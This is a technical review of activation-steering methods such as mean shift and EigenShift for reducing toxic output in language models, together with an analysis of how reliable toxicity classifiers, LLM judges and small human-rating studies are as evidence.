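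For toxicity, the evidence does not support a simple rule about which layer to steer. In the LinEAS experiments, a mean shift at one middle layer had no consistent effect at strength 1. Fereidouni and colleagues also steered a single layer near the middle, but they tried many strengths and reduced toxicity. The methods they compared ranked the same at layer 18 as at layer 15, although testing two nearby layers provides little evidence about the rest of the model. Singh and colleagues reduced toxicity in GPT-2 large by steering only the last layer, whereas LiSeCo had no visible effect on language when applied at the last layer.

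The best layer for detecting toxicity can differ from the best layer for changing it. For CAST, the best detection layers were among the first nine in all three models, well before the layers it shifted. No layer number, relative depth or part of a layer has worked best in every model, so a developer has to test several places in each model, each at several strengths.

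## What measurements inside the model show

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, probes of Qwen2.5-7B show that mean shift moves most toxic hidden states into the region where non-toxic states normally lie. The probes also show that the shift disturbs information about topic and does not remove the information about toxicity. Other researchers report more than one direction that represents toxicity inside a model, although some of their evidence is weaker than it looks.

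### Probes before and after the shift

The experimenters probed the last-layer states of the balanced prompt set described earlier, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their probes were neural networks with five hidden layers. A frozen probe is trained on the original states and then classifies the changed ones, like a part of the system that cannot adapt to the change. A fresh probe is trained on the changed states, so its accuracy shows how much information about toxicity they still contain.

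| Change to the states | Toxic states classified as non-toxic (frozen probe) | Topic accuracy (frozen probe) | Toxicity accuracy (fresh probe) | Toxicity accuracy after undoing the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 52.0% | 86.8% | – |
| Mean shift | 79.5% | 47.9% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Activation addition | 99.4% | 40.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mean-and-covariance matching | 93.7% | 41.7% | 71.3% | 84.9% |
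| Autoencoder, state replaced | 92.9% | 44.8% | 77.1% | 77.1% (no inverse) |
| Autoencoder, difference added at strength 1 | 71.3% | 47.6% | – | – |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction without steering | 9.2% | 49.1% | – | – |

The frozen probe misclassified 14.6% of the toxic states as non-toxic before the mean shift and 79.5% after it. Assuming that few states changed in the other direction, the shift flipped about three quarters of the states that the probe had originally classified as toxic. The probe still classified about a fifth of all the toxic states as toxic, which can be expected when every state is shifted by the same amount in the same direction.

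### The overlap of toxicity and topic

To measure topic, the experimenters computed a sentence embedding for each prompt (a vector that represents its meaning) and sorted the embeddings into 20 clusters. Knowing only a prompt's cluster was enough to predict its toxicity with 71.4% accuracy. For two equally large classes, the best possible accuracy from topic alone is

$$\frac12+\frac14\sum_{k}\left|p_t(k)-p_n(k)\right|,$$

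where $p_t(k)$ and $p_n(k)$ are the shares of toxic and non-toxic prompts with topic $k$. An accuracy of 71.4% means that about 43% of the toxic prompts would have to change topic before both classes had the same mix.

This difference enters the difference vector directly. If $m_{t,k}$ and $m_{n,k}$ are the average toxic and non-toxic states within topic $k$, then

$$d=\sum_k p_n(k)\,(m_{n,k}-m_{t,k})+\sum_k\big(p_n(k)-p_t(k)\big)\,m_{t,k}.$$

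The first sum compares toxic and non-toxic prompts on the same topic. The second moves states from topics common in toxic text toward topics common in harmless text. DeStein's matched pairs should remove most of the second sum.

The frozen topic probe's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 47.9% with mean shift and to 40.1% with activation addition, which fits this account. But a frozen probe loses accuracy on any states that differ from those it was trained on. Passing the states through the autoencoder without steering lowered topic accuracy to 49.1%, so part of the loss with mean shift may come simply from disturbing the states. The sentence embeddings used for clustering probably reflect swearing, in which case some "topics" are partly groups of abusive prompts and 71.4% overstates the true overlap.

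The overlap also limits how much toxicity information a method can remove without harming content. If a method keeps all the topic information, a probe can still predict toxicity with 71.4% accuracy. Mean-and-covariance matching reduced the fresh probe's accuracy to almost exactly this level, but it also reduced topic accuracy by ten percentage points.

### Undoing the shift

Anyone who knows the difference vector $d$ and the strength $\alpha$ can recover the original state from a shifted state $h'$ by calculating $h=h'-\alpha d$. Mean-and-covariance matching is also reversible. In the table, fresh probes identified toxicity with 71.3% accuracy in the changed states and 84.9% after the experimenters reversed the map, close to the 86.8% for untouched states, so the map had hidden most of the information without removing it.

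Mean shift did not hide toxicity from fresh probes, which were right 99.2% of the time after the shift, more often than before. Equal class means guard only against linear classifiers, and these probes are non-linear, but that does not explain why accuracy rose. It most likely rose because the experimenters used the true label to decide how to shift each state, which can leave traces of the label. When they shifted Llama-2-7B states toward the opposite gender, fresh probes' accuracy at identifying the original gender also rose, from 78.1% to 93.8%. True labels are not available during generation, and shifting every state equally would leave the accuracy for toxicity at about 86.8%.

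After selective application, the original state can't always be recovered. On the scale used earlier, where the boundary of the nearest-mean test is at 0 and a full shift adds 1, a state that ends at 0.5 may have started there or been shifted from −0.5. The same ambiguity applies to every state between 0 and 1. States below 0 must have been shifted, and states at 1 or above can't have been shifted.

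Whether reversibility matters depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Someone who has the model's weights does not need to reverse the shift, because they can run the model without it. A user who only receives text from a hosted model never sees the hidden states. Mean shift can therefore make accidental abusive text rarer, but it cannot stop someone who has the weights from producing such text deliberately.

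### Why a changed probe reading is not changed text

For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe results and the toxicity of the generated text favored different methods. The frozen probe classified 79.5% of toxic states as non-toxic after mean shift, but only 71.3% after the autoencoder's difference was added at strength 1. Yet the autoencoder left less toxicity in the generated text than mean shift did, even when mean shift was applied at strength 1.5.

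This can happen because a probe and the output layer use different directions. Suppose a linear probe has the weights $w$, and the output matrix has the rows $u_a$ and $u_b$ for a swearword and a harmless alternative. Moving a last-layer state by $\delta$ changes the probe's score by $w\cdot\delta$ but changes the log-odds of the swearword against the alternative by

$$(u_a-u_b)\cdot\delta .$$

Suppose the probe's weight vector $w$ is (1, 0), and $u_a-u_b$, the difference between the output vectors for a swearword and an alternative word, is (0, 1). A shift of (−3, 0) then lowers the probe's score by 3 but leaves the odds of the swearword unchanged. A shift of (0, −3) divides those odds by about 20 without changing the probe's score. Real vectors will rarely be exactly perpendicular, but training a probe does not push $w$ to align with the directions that determine the model's next word.

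### Several directions across layers

The difference vector can combine several toxic directions, but always in the same proportions. CHaRS is meant to ease this limit by using several centroids.

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in the feedforward steps of GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B. Each feedforward step outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in the model's parameters, with weights that depend on the current state. They ranked these vectors by how closely they aligned with a probe's toxic direction. Removing the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3. Some vectors that appeared non-toxic also promoted swearwords when their weight was negative.

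This shows that toxicity does not depend on a few stored vectors. There could still be a single toxic direction, because many of GPT-2 Medium's roughly 98,000 stored vectors may point partly the same way.

Duan and colleagues used 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences to find the direction at each layer along which the differences within pairs varied most. In Qwen3, the directions at layers 20 and 21 were almost identical, but those at more distant layers were often much less similar. Several directions in the middle layers were close to swearwords in the vocabulary, while the one at layer 27 was close to "Conference" and "Broadcasting". Duan and colleagues conclude that the model has several toxic directions, which different layers share. Noise could instead explain part of the result, because the main direction of variation may have little to do with toxicity at layers where the toxicity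 signal is weak.

To test whether layers share a toxic direction, they also added 100 times the direction from layer 20 to average harmless states at the first and last layers. The nearest vocabulary items then became swearwords. This test is less informative than it seems, because it projects every state through the same output matrix $E$:

$$E(x+100\,v)=Ex+100\,Ev .$$

If $v$ points to swearwords at layer 20, adding a large enough multiple of it to any state will produce swearwords, whether or not the first layer uses that direction.

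Results from GLOSS, the method built on this analysis, give some practical support for using several directions. GLOSS collects the most toxic directions from all layers, reduces them to a small set and removes that set from the feedforward weights. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered toxicity from 0.452 to 0.253, while ProFS, which removes a separate set at each layer, lowered it to 0.317. On Gemma2-9B, the two methods were nearly equal (0.228 and 0.231). Duan and colleagues did not include a mean shift in the comparison.

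### Different kinds of toxic text

A vector computed from all toxic comments mostly reflects the common kinds. Of the roughly 15,000 toxic Jigsaw comments, 8,449 are obscene and 7,877 insulting, but only 1,405 attack an identity group and 478 contain a threat. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) trained a separate probe vector for each of these four categories in GPT-2 large, and a fifth for toxic comments that fit none of them. At each step, their method subtracts the vector most similar to the current text, or none if every similarity is negative.

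The vectors for insults and obscenity were very similar, with a cosine of 0.76. The cosine for obscenity and threats was only 0.18, so a state would have to move about 5.5 units along the obscenity vector to move 1 unit in the threat direction. The differences between class means may be more alike than these vectors, because Cho and colleagues trained the vectors to tell the categories apart, which emphasises whatever the categories do not share.

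They then sorted challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts by their main category and compared the category vectors with one vector for all toxicity.

| Category | GPT-2 large, untouched | One vector | Category vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 (−48%) | 0.213 (−53%) |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 (−47%) | 0.108 (−71%) |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 (−41%) | 0.148 (−72%) |
| Identity attack | 0.465 | 0.315 (−32%) | 0.139 (−70%) |

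The single vector had a weaker effect on threats and identity attacks, reducing toxicity by 41% and 32%, though Cho and colleagues write that it failed on them. They attribute the weakness to the small number of examples, but that can only be part of the explanation, because the category vectors also helped greatly with insults, one of the largest groups. Some of the improvement probably comes from skipping text that resembles no category. With the complete method, toxicity rose from 0.089 to 0.145 when the software always subtracted a vector.

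The four named groups also miss a lot of toxic text. Without the fifth vector, which covers toxic comments outside those groups, toxicity rose from 0.140 to 0.274. Forcing the vectors to be less similar during training made almost no difference (toxicity was 0.140 with or without it), so having a suitable vector for each text seems to matter more than keeping the vectors distinct.

### Toxicity features from sparse autoencoders

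A sparse autoencoder offers a way to look for directions without defining categories in advance. It is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large collection:

$$h\approx b+\sum_{f} c_f\,v_f,\qquad c_f\ge 0 .$$

Training makes most coefficients $c_f$ zero for any given state. Each direction $v_f$ with its coefficient is called a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as swearing. The collection for GPT-2 small has about 25,000 features, although the model's hidden states have only 768 dimensions.

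Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, ran a list of profane and derogatory terms through GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B and noted which features responded most strongly or most often. They discarded irrelevant features by hand, leaving three to eight toxicity features per layer. They then subtracted one feature's direction from every state. Like mean shift, this moves every state by the same vector, but the vector comes from a feature rather than from class means.

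In GPT-2 small, subtracting a feature at layer 5 brought toxicity almost to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but nearly all the text was incoherent from a strength of 1.5. In Gemma, toxicity fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5 and the text stayed about as fluent as before. Scores on seven standard language tests hardly changed in either model, even though GPT-2's text had become incoherent, which is a reason not to rely on such tests alone to detect damage. Setting a feature's coefficient to zero, which changes only states where the feature is active, lowered toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma.

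The number of toxicity features found depends on the size of the autoencoder, so it does not establish how many toxic directions the model has. When the autoencoder for Gemma had 65,000 features instead of 16,000, the toxicity features split into narrower ones, and subtracting the best single feature left toxicity 0.062 higher on average. Subtracting the sum of the narrower features reduced this gap to 0.01. That sum is also one fixed vector, so these results are compatible with shifting along a single direction, as long as the vector covers enough kinds of toxicity. The results mainly concern explicit language, though, because Goyal and colleagues used swearwords and slurs to find the features.

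### Detecting toxicity and producing it

A model needs to recognise abuse to summarise a complaint or answer a question about a slur. In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues argue that many methods do not distinguish the parts of a model that detect toxicity from those that produce it, and damage both. Their method, EigenShift, changes only the output matrix $W$, which turns the last hidden state into word scores.

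EigenShift uses singular value decomposition to write this matrix as $W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns $v_i$ of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, and each singular value in $\Sigma$ determines how strongly one of them affects the word scores. Shaik and colleagues let the model write, use a classifier to find the toxic words, and collect the hidden states from which the model produced them. For each direction they calculate

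$$\Delta_i=v_i\cdot(\mu_t-\mu_n)=-\,v_i\cdot d ,$$

where the two means now come from states just before toxic and non-toxic words. They select the directions with the largest values and multiply their singular values by a factor $c$ below 1.

This change to the weights has the same effect on the word scores as changing the last hidden state to

$$h'=h-(1-c)\sum_{i\in T}(v_i\cdot h)\,v_i ,$$

where $T$ is the set of selected directions. EigenShift is thus closely related to mean shift at the last layer. Both start from a difference between class means, but EigenShift shrinks the state along selected directions in proportion to its size there, whereas mean shift adds a constant. The more important difference is in the labels. Mean shift usually takes its states from abusive text that the model has processed, and EigenShift takes them from the moment before the model writes abuse itself.

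Shaik and colleagues report 58% less toxicity with what they call a minimal rise in perplexity, of 3.62 points. They also report a combined score of 60.37%, the harmonic mean of the toxicity reduction and $1/(1+P)$, where $P$ is the relative change in perplexity. If all three figures describe the same model, $P$ must be about 0.59, so perplexity rose considerably, from roughly 6 to 10. Any method that changes only the last layer, including mean shift applied there, leaves the earlier layers' processing of a given text intact, so EigenShift is not unique in preserving toxicity detection in those layers.

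Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, raise a broader objection to class averages: the resulting direction may predict toxicity without causing it. (Himanshu Singh, the first author, did not take part in the 2024 work on mean matching.) Their method finds toxic words in the model's own continuations by masking each word and checking whether the toxicity score drops. It then calculates how the hidden state would have to change to make each toxic word $y$ more probable. When the state feeds directly into the output layer, this gradient is

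$$\nabla_h\log p(y\mid h)=u_y-\sum_v p(v\mid h)\,u_v ,$$

the output row of the toxic word minus the average row of all words, weighted by probability. The method combines the main directions among these gradients and removes part of the state's component along them. Toxicity fell by 38% in Mistral-7B. The gradient describes what would change the next word, while the difference vector describes where toxic states lie, and mean shift works only to the extent that the two agree.

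### A warning from protein models

Some language models generate proteins, one amino acid at a time. In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) tested steering on one such model, ProGen2, after training it further on proteins from groups such as spiders and snakes, whose venoms contain many toxins. Probes could tell toxic (here meaning poisonous) proteins from non-toxic ones, with increasing accuracy in later layers, so this information was available inside the model.

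The researchers computed the difference between the toxic and non-toxic class means and applied it at all layers. Adding this toxic direction and removing it both sharply lowered the share of proteins that a classifier rated toxic, although adding it should have raised that share. Most of these interventions also made the proteins less like natural ones and less likely to fold into a stable structure. The interventions seem to have disrupted the model in general, so that it produced poor proteins, which are rarely toxic. When the researchers changed one layer at a time, only the last layers, 26 and 27, responded as expected.

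The same mistake is possible with text, as the damage from all-layer mean shifts showed earlier, though the result may not carry over to insults. The obvious control is to repeat the experiment with the reversed vector and with a random vector of equal length.

| Vector added | Expected toxicity if the shift is selective | Expected toxicity if it only disrupts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vector | Lower | Lower |
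| Reversed difference vector | Higher | Lower |
| Random vector of equal length | Almost unchanged | Lower |

Hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B have about 3,600 dimensions, so a random vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with the difference vector. Adding it would disturb the state but hardly move it toward either class. A stricter control would split the non-toxic texts at random, subtract one half's mean from the other's and scale the result to the right length. This vector would follow the natural variation of the hidden states more closely.

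The mean-shift experiments on toxic text do not appear to include either control, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports neither for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper does report a related check for its autoencoder. Reconstructing each state without steering lowered toxicity from 0.163 to 0.145, while replacing each state with its non-toxic version lowered toxicity to 0.050. The disturbance from reconstruction alone therefore accounted for about a sixth of the larger reduction.

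Duan and colleagues reversed the weights of the stored vectors in Qwen3-0.6B so that they pointed away from the toxic direction, and toxicity fell almost to zero. When the vectors pointed toward the toxic direction, toxicity stayed high. In four larger models, they also removed randomly chosen directions instead of toxic ones. In Qwen3-8B, this raised perplexity from 10.60 to 13.83, more than removing the toxic directions did, but toxicity barely changed, going from 0.452 to 0.462. The other three models showed the same pattern, with toxicity never changing by more than 0.014. Moderate damage to the model therefore does not seem to make text less toxic by itself. This is evidence against disruption as the main reason mild shifts reduce toxicity, but disruption could still be the main reason when shifts are strong enough to make the text incoherent.

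## Human ratings and the reliability of toxicity scores

Nearly all the evidence that mean shift reduces toxicity comes from automatic classifier scores. There appear to be no published human ratings of text steered with a one-layer mean shift. The closest human test, in *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), evaluates a related method and is too small to show whether people notice a difference. Offensive words raise these classifier scores sharply, so a score can fall because the text is less hostile or merely because it contains fewer such words.

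### How the scorers work

Perspective API, Detoxify and the RoBERTa toxicity classifier are neural networks that learned from comments with human labels. In outline, each converts a text $x$ into a vector $e(x)$ and computes

$$\sigma(w\cdot e(x)+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Detoxify builds on BERT, a network that processes the words before and after each word together, and RoBERTa is a later version of the same design. Both classifiers are free and run on the researcher's own computer. Their makers trained them on Jigsaw comments.

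*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) explains that the makers of Perspective, an online service that scores text for toxicity, calibrate its scores with isotonic regression. This method fits a curve that never falls, which maps the network's raw scores to the share of texts that readers find toxic.

These scores estimate the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A classifier may therefore give a mild insult a higher score than a veiled threat. The calibration also holds only for text similar to the comments used to fit the curve, and a 20-token fragment from a steered model is rather different from those comments.

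Language-model judges rate text according to instructions. Llama Guard and PolyGuard, which were trained for this task, receive a prompt and its response, label the response safe or unsafe, and name any categories it violates, including hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and privacy. The share of responses labeled unsafe therefore covers more than toxicity, and abuse in the prompt may influence the label given to a harmless response.

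### Two judges on the same text

In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) ran both judges on the same outputs. Their method, TRNE, edits the weights of selected layers using the difference between the average activations for toxic and neutral prompts. The scoring problems would be the same for mean shift, though it is a different method. The rows below are all for edits to the feedforward steps.

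| Model and edit | Llama Guard: unsafe, before and after | PolyGuard: unsafe, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 5 layers, strength 2 | 0.4% to 0% | 28.2% to 24.8% | 29.9 to 30.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 5 layers, strength 5 | 2.2% to 1.0% | 37.8% to 32.2% | 22.2 to 24.8 |
| TinyLlama, 10 layers, strength 2 | 4.4% to 3.0% | 44.6% to 29.8% | 17.6 to 19.5 |
| Qwen, 10 layers, strength 5 | 2.6% to 2.6% | 44.8% to 38.2% | 18.2 to 35.8 |
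| Llama 3.2, 10 layers, strength 20 | 2.2% to 0% | 39.8% to 0% | 22.2 to 9,297 |

Before any edit, PolyGuard flagged 10 to 70 times as many outputs as Llama Guard. Beniwal and Singh describe the first row as complete elimination of unsafe outputs under Llama Guard. The percentages rise in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 outputs per test. If so, the edit eliminated two unsafe outputs there.

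When Beniwal and Singh edited the attention steps instead, the judges' scores moved in opposite directions. PolyGuard's rate rose by 4.6 points in TinyLlama and 3.6 points in Llama 3.2, while Llama Guard's results improved. They suggest that the edited models refused more often and that PolyGuard penalises refusals. This is plausible, but the percentages alone cannot confirm it.

The model in the last row no longer writes language, yet both judges rate it perfectly safe. The same settings also broke Gemma, raising its perplexity to 1,745, but there PolyGuard's unsafe rate rose by 21 points. Verdicts on broken text are therefore close to meaningless, whether safe or unsafe. The mean-shift experiments had the same problem when the all-layer shift broke DeepSeek-7B and its toxicity score fell almost to zero.

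Toxicity scorers also give different results in research on mean shift. In the PID steering experiments, when Gemma was not steered, the language-model judge flagged about three times as many of its continuations as the toxicity classifier did. Both flagged fewer continuations after steering, which is better evidence that steering reduces toxicity than either result alone.

### Misses and false alarms

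Saglam and Kalogerias cite 88% agreement between Perspective and human raters at a threshold of 0.5. This figure comes from Gehman and colleagues, who judged 100 web documents themselves in 2020. On 100 texts by GPT-2, agreement was only 80%.

The effect of such errors depends on their type. Let $r$ be the true share of toxic texts, $s$ the share of these that the classifier flags, and $f$ the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. The measured share is then

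$$\hat r = s\,r+f\,(1-r).$$

Suppose the classifier flags 80% of toxic texts ($s$) and 2% of non-toxic texts ($f$). If steering reduces the true share of toxic texts from 4% to 1%, the measured share falls from 5.1% to 2.8%. The true reduction is 75%, but the measured reduction is 46%, because about 70% of the texts the classifier still flags are false alarms. This fits the finding in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) that human raters often disagreed with high toxicity scores after strong interventions.

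Classifier errors can also make steering look effective when it is not. If steering leaves the true share at 4% but makes the toxic texts harder to recognise, so that $s$ drops from 80% to 40%, the measured share falls from 5.1% to 3.5%, an apparent reduction of 31%. As long as the classifier does better than chance, this can happen only if steering changes the error rates, because constant error rates can only make a real reduction look smaller.

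### Offensive words and hostile meaning

Steering could change the classifier's error rates because the data used to compute the shift and the data used to train the classifier have a common origin. In the LinEAS experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues derived the shifts from Jigsaw comments and scored the output with the RoBERTa classifier, which was also trained on Jigsaw comments. Singh and colleagues' class means and Perspective's training data both drew on Wikipedia comments. The Qwen2.5-7B retest used Perspective scores to label the prompts and Detoxify to score the output.

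A result can still be valid when the shift and the classifier are built from related data, because the model writes new text that neither has processed before. However, both may miss the same kinds of toxic text. If swearing is the easiest way to recognise toxic comments in these data, it will dominate both the difference vector and the classifier's score.

For example, suppose that 10 of 100 continuations are hostile and contain swearwords, 5 are hostile without swearwords, and 5 are friendly with swearwords. A classifier flags all 15 texts with swearwords and 1 of the 5 hostile texts without them, for a total of 16. A shift then removes all the swearwords, but 5 of the 10 hostile texts that contained them remain hostile in politer language. That leaves 10 hostile texts, all without swearwords, and the classifier flags 2 of them. Measured toxicity has fallen by 88%, from 16 flagged texts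 to 2, but the number of hostile texts has fallen by only a third, from 15 to 10.

In one example from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Detoxify scored a compliment as toxic. The prompt was about someone who, "frankly, isn't an idiot", and the unsteered model continued by praising a person on a show for not being "a complete idiot". Detoxify gave this continuation a toxicity score of at least 0.65. The steered continuation mentioned watching *The Office* and scored below 0.01. This example used the non-linear map, not mean shift, but a penalty on the word "idiot" would have produced the same apparent success.

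Evaluation is most circular when a method is graded by the same scorer it uses during generation. Saglam and Kalogerias repeatedly make small random changes to the prompt's initial vectors, let the model continue the text, and use the toxicity scores to estimate which change would lower the score. They stop when the score falls below 0.5. If the same scorer then grades the result, any toxic text that it wrongly rates as non-toxic will count as a success. Mean shift is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't use the scorer during generation.

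### Hate without slurs

Hostile text with few offensive words is a better test of meaning. Wang and colleagues steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts from Implicit Hate, a collection of indirect hate speech, and ParaDetox, whose toxic sentences are more explicit. The table gives average Detoxify scores.

| Model | Implicit Hate: untouched | Implicit Hate: steered | ParaDetox: untouched | ParaDetox: steered |
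|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.299 | 0.214 (−28%) | 0.475 | 0.364 (−23%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.228 | 0.155 (−32%) | 0.387 | 0.348 (−10%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.236 | 0.194 (−18%) | 0.310 | 0.248 (−20%) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.283 | 0.145 (−49%) | 0.456 | 0.381 (−16%) |

The relative reduction was at least as large on Implicit Hate in three of the four models. One example starts with a claim about why illegal immigrants are in the country. The unsteered model wrote that they steal jobs and commit crimes, while the steered model wrote that they seek better opportunities. Neither version contains a slur, so steering can change a text's meaning as well as its vocabulary.

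However, Detoxify is poorly suited to this test. Its average score for the datasets' own texts is 0.89 on ParaDetox and 0.41 on Implicit Hate. Harmless sentences in Implicit Hate may explain part of this gap, but Detoxify probably also misses much of the indirect hate, so it can't show how much of that hate remains after steering.

The result may not carry over to mean shift either, because Wang and colleagues steered with pairs of sentences rather than Jigsaw comments. They had Vicuna-13B write a toxic and a polite version of each sentence, and used the differences between the versions. Differences in topic should largely cancel, as with DeStein's matched pairs.

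### Dialect and mentions of minorities

Classifiers also flag harmless text because of who wrote it or whom it mentions. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The classifiers had learned this bias from human labels. Gehman and colleagues warned in 2020 that Perspective overestimates the toxicity of text that mentions minorities.

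In the 2021 paper *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Albert Xu and colleagues found that several detoxification methods made language models worse at predicting text, especially African American English and text that mentions minorities. Welbl and colleagues found the same year that detoxified models were worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Both papers tested older methods, such as further training and classifier-guided generation.

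Mean shift could have the same effect through its class means. Suppose 15% of the comments labeled toxic are in African American English, compared with 8% of those labeled non-toxic. If the dialect adds the same vector to every hidden state, the difference vector contains −0.07 times that vector. A full shift then moves every state 7% of the way from this dialect toward other English, and a stronger shift moves it further. The nearest-mean test would make this worse, because harmless text in the dialect would lie closer to the toxic mean and trigger the shift more often.

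The experiments on mean shift do not show how large this effect is. They measured damage mainly on Wikipedia text, which contains little dialect, so perplexity there could stay nearly unchanged while the model gets worse for some users. In newer work, Wang and colleagues also warn that biases in toxicity data may affect some communities more than others, but they do not settle the question, and they note that their results cover only English.

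### Human ratings of steered text

CausalDetox steers selected attention heads, so its human ratings are not ratings of a one-layer mean shift. Wang and colleagues estimate how much toxicity depends on each head and rank the heads by this estimate. They use the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the chance that a text would be toxic with a feature present and non-toxic without it. They then add the average difference between non-toxic and toxic activations to the highest-ranking heads. This vector is closely related to the difference between class means.

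The human test used 60 prompts, 20 from each of three datasets. LLaMA-3-8B continued each prompt without steering, with standard inference-time intervention (ITI), and with CausalDetox on 36 attention heads. In this comparison, ITI adds the same kind of vector as CausalDetox but selects heads by how accurately a probe on each one detects toxicity. Two raters labelled the outputs in random order without being told which method produced them. They scored fluency from 0 to 2.

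| Method | Toxicity, human raters | Fluency, human raters | Detoxify score, average of the three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.240 | 1.89 | 0.341 |
| ITI | 0.203 (−15%) | 1.75 | 0.274 (−20%) |
| CausalDetox | 0.184 (−23%) | 1.79 | 0.254 (−26%) |

The human ratings and Detoxify show similar relative reductions, but chance could easily have produced the human result. With 60 outputs per method, the drop from 0.240 to 0.184 amounts to between three and four outputs, and the gap between CausalDetox and ITI to about one. The standard error of the drop is about 0.07, which is larger than the drop. Detecting a drop of this size with 80% power at the 5% significance level would require roughly 830 independent outputs per method.

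The raters agreed on toxicity in 87% of cases, but chance agreement would also be high because most outputs were non-toxic. Two raters who each called 21% of the outputs toxic at random would agree 67% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore about 0.61.

Both raters were among the paper's authors, and the rating instructions may have weakened the blinding. The instructions use a sentence about women obeying their husbands as an example of "toxic" text and one about mutual respect in marriage as an example of "non-toxic" text. These closely resemble the unsteered and steered outputs that the paper prints as examples, so a rater who knew those outputs could often have guessed which method produced a text.

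The number of rated outputs is unclear too. Three methods and 60 prompts give 180 outputs, but according to the instructions, each rater evaluates only 60. With two yes-or-no ratings per output, each method's average would be a multiple of 1/120 if 60 of its outputs were rated, or of 1/40 if 20 were. None of the three reported averages is a multiple of either fraction. Some ratings may be missing, or the averages may come from a different calculation.

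The LinEAS experiments also included human judgements, but only of images, so they are not evidence about toxic text. Ten participants made 1,000 choices between pictures in different styles and preferred LinEAS in 63% of cases.

### The number of continuations

The number of continuations affects not only expected maximum toxicity itself, as described earlier, but also the size of the reported reduction. Suppose that each continuation has a probability $q$ of scoring 0.9 and otherwise scores 0.1, independently of the others. With $n$ continuations per prompt, the expected maximum is

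$$0.1+0.8\,\big(1-(1-q)^n\big).$$

The table compares an untouched model with $q=4\%$ and a steered model with half that probability.

| Continuations per prompt | Untouched | Steered | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 10% |

Steering always halves the number of toxic continuations here, but the reported reduction varies between 10% and 33% depending on the number of attempts per prompt. With few attempts, most prompts produce no toxic text from either model, and with very many attempts, nearly all prompts produce some from both.

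Saglam and Kalogerias take the maximum toxicity score over three continuations, whereas Singh and colleagues take it over 25. Saglam and Kalogerias also sample at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model choose the most probable token almost every time. The three continuations will therefore often be nearly identical, and their maximum score will be close to the score of a single one.

Taking the maximum also favors continuations that the classifier scored too high. If 25 continuations are equally harmless and their scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.10 above the average, compared with about 0.04 for three continuations. Averaging over thousands of prompts does not remove this bias.

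### Repeating a measurement

A model that always chooses the most probable token should produce the same text every time on identical hardware, but its output can change on different hardware. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports that 232 of 1,000 continuations differed when unmodified Qwen2.5-7B ran on two types of graphics processor.

Because of rounding, the same model can produce different text on different processors. Processors add numbers in different orders, and the order can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum is rounded down, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Token scores can therefore differ slightly between processors. If the top two tokens are almost tied, their order may change, and the text then differs from that point on. A chance of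 about 1.3% per token is enough to change 23% of 20-token continuations.

These changes will mostly cancel out in an average, but if the score of a changed continuation typically rises or falls by 0.3, the average over 1,000 prompts will still shift by about 0.005. That is larger than the differences of 0.002 to 0.004 between some methods in the retest. The retest avoided this problem because all its figures came from one run.

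Random sampling causes larger differences. Beniwal and Singh report PolyGuard rates of 37.8% and 39.8% for the same unmodified Llama model in two separate comparisons. With 500 outputs, chance alone could easily produce a two-point gap.

Perspective's scores for the same text can also change over time, because Jigsaw (2021) announced that it would keep retraining the models. This may already have affected the comparisons on GPT-2 large. Saglam and Kalogerias, who still used Perspective for a paper published in 2026, therefore reran all the competing methods and rescored them. This is the only safe way to compare methods with a scorer that changes, and it works only while the company continues to offer the service. With Detoxify or the RoBERTa classifier, researchers can keep a copy of the exact version and rescore old text years later.
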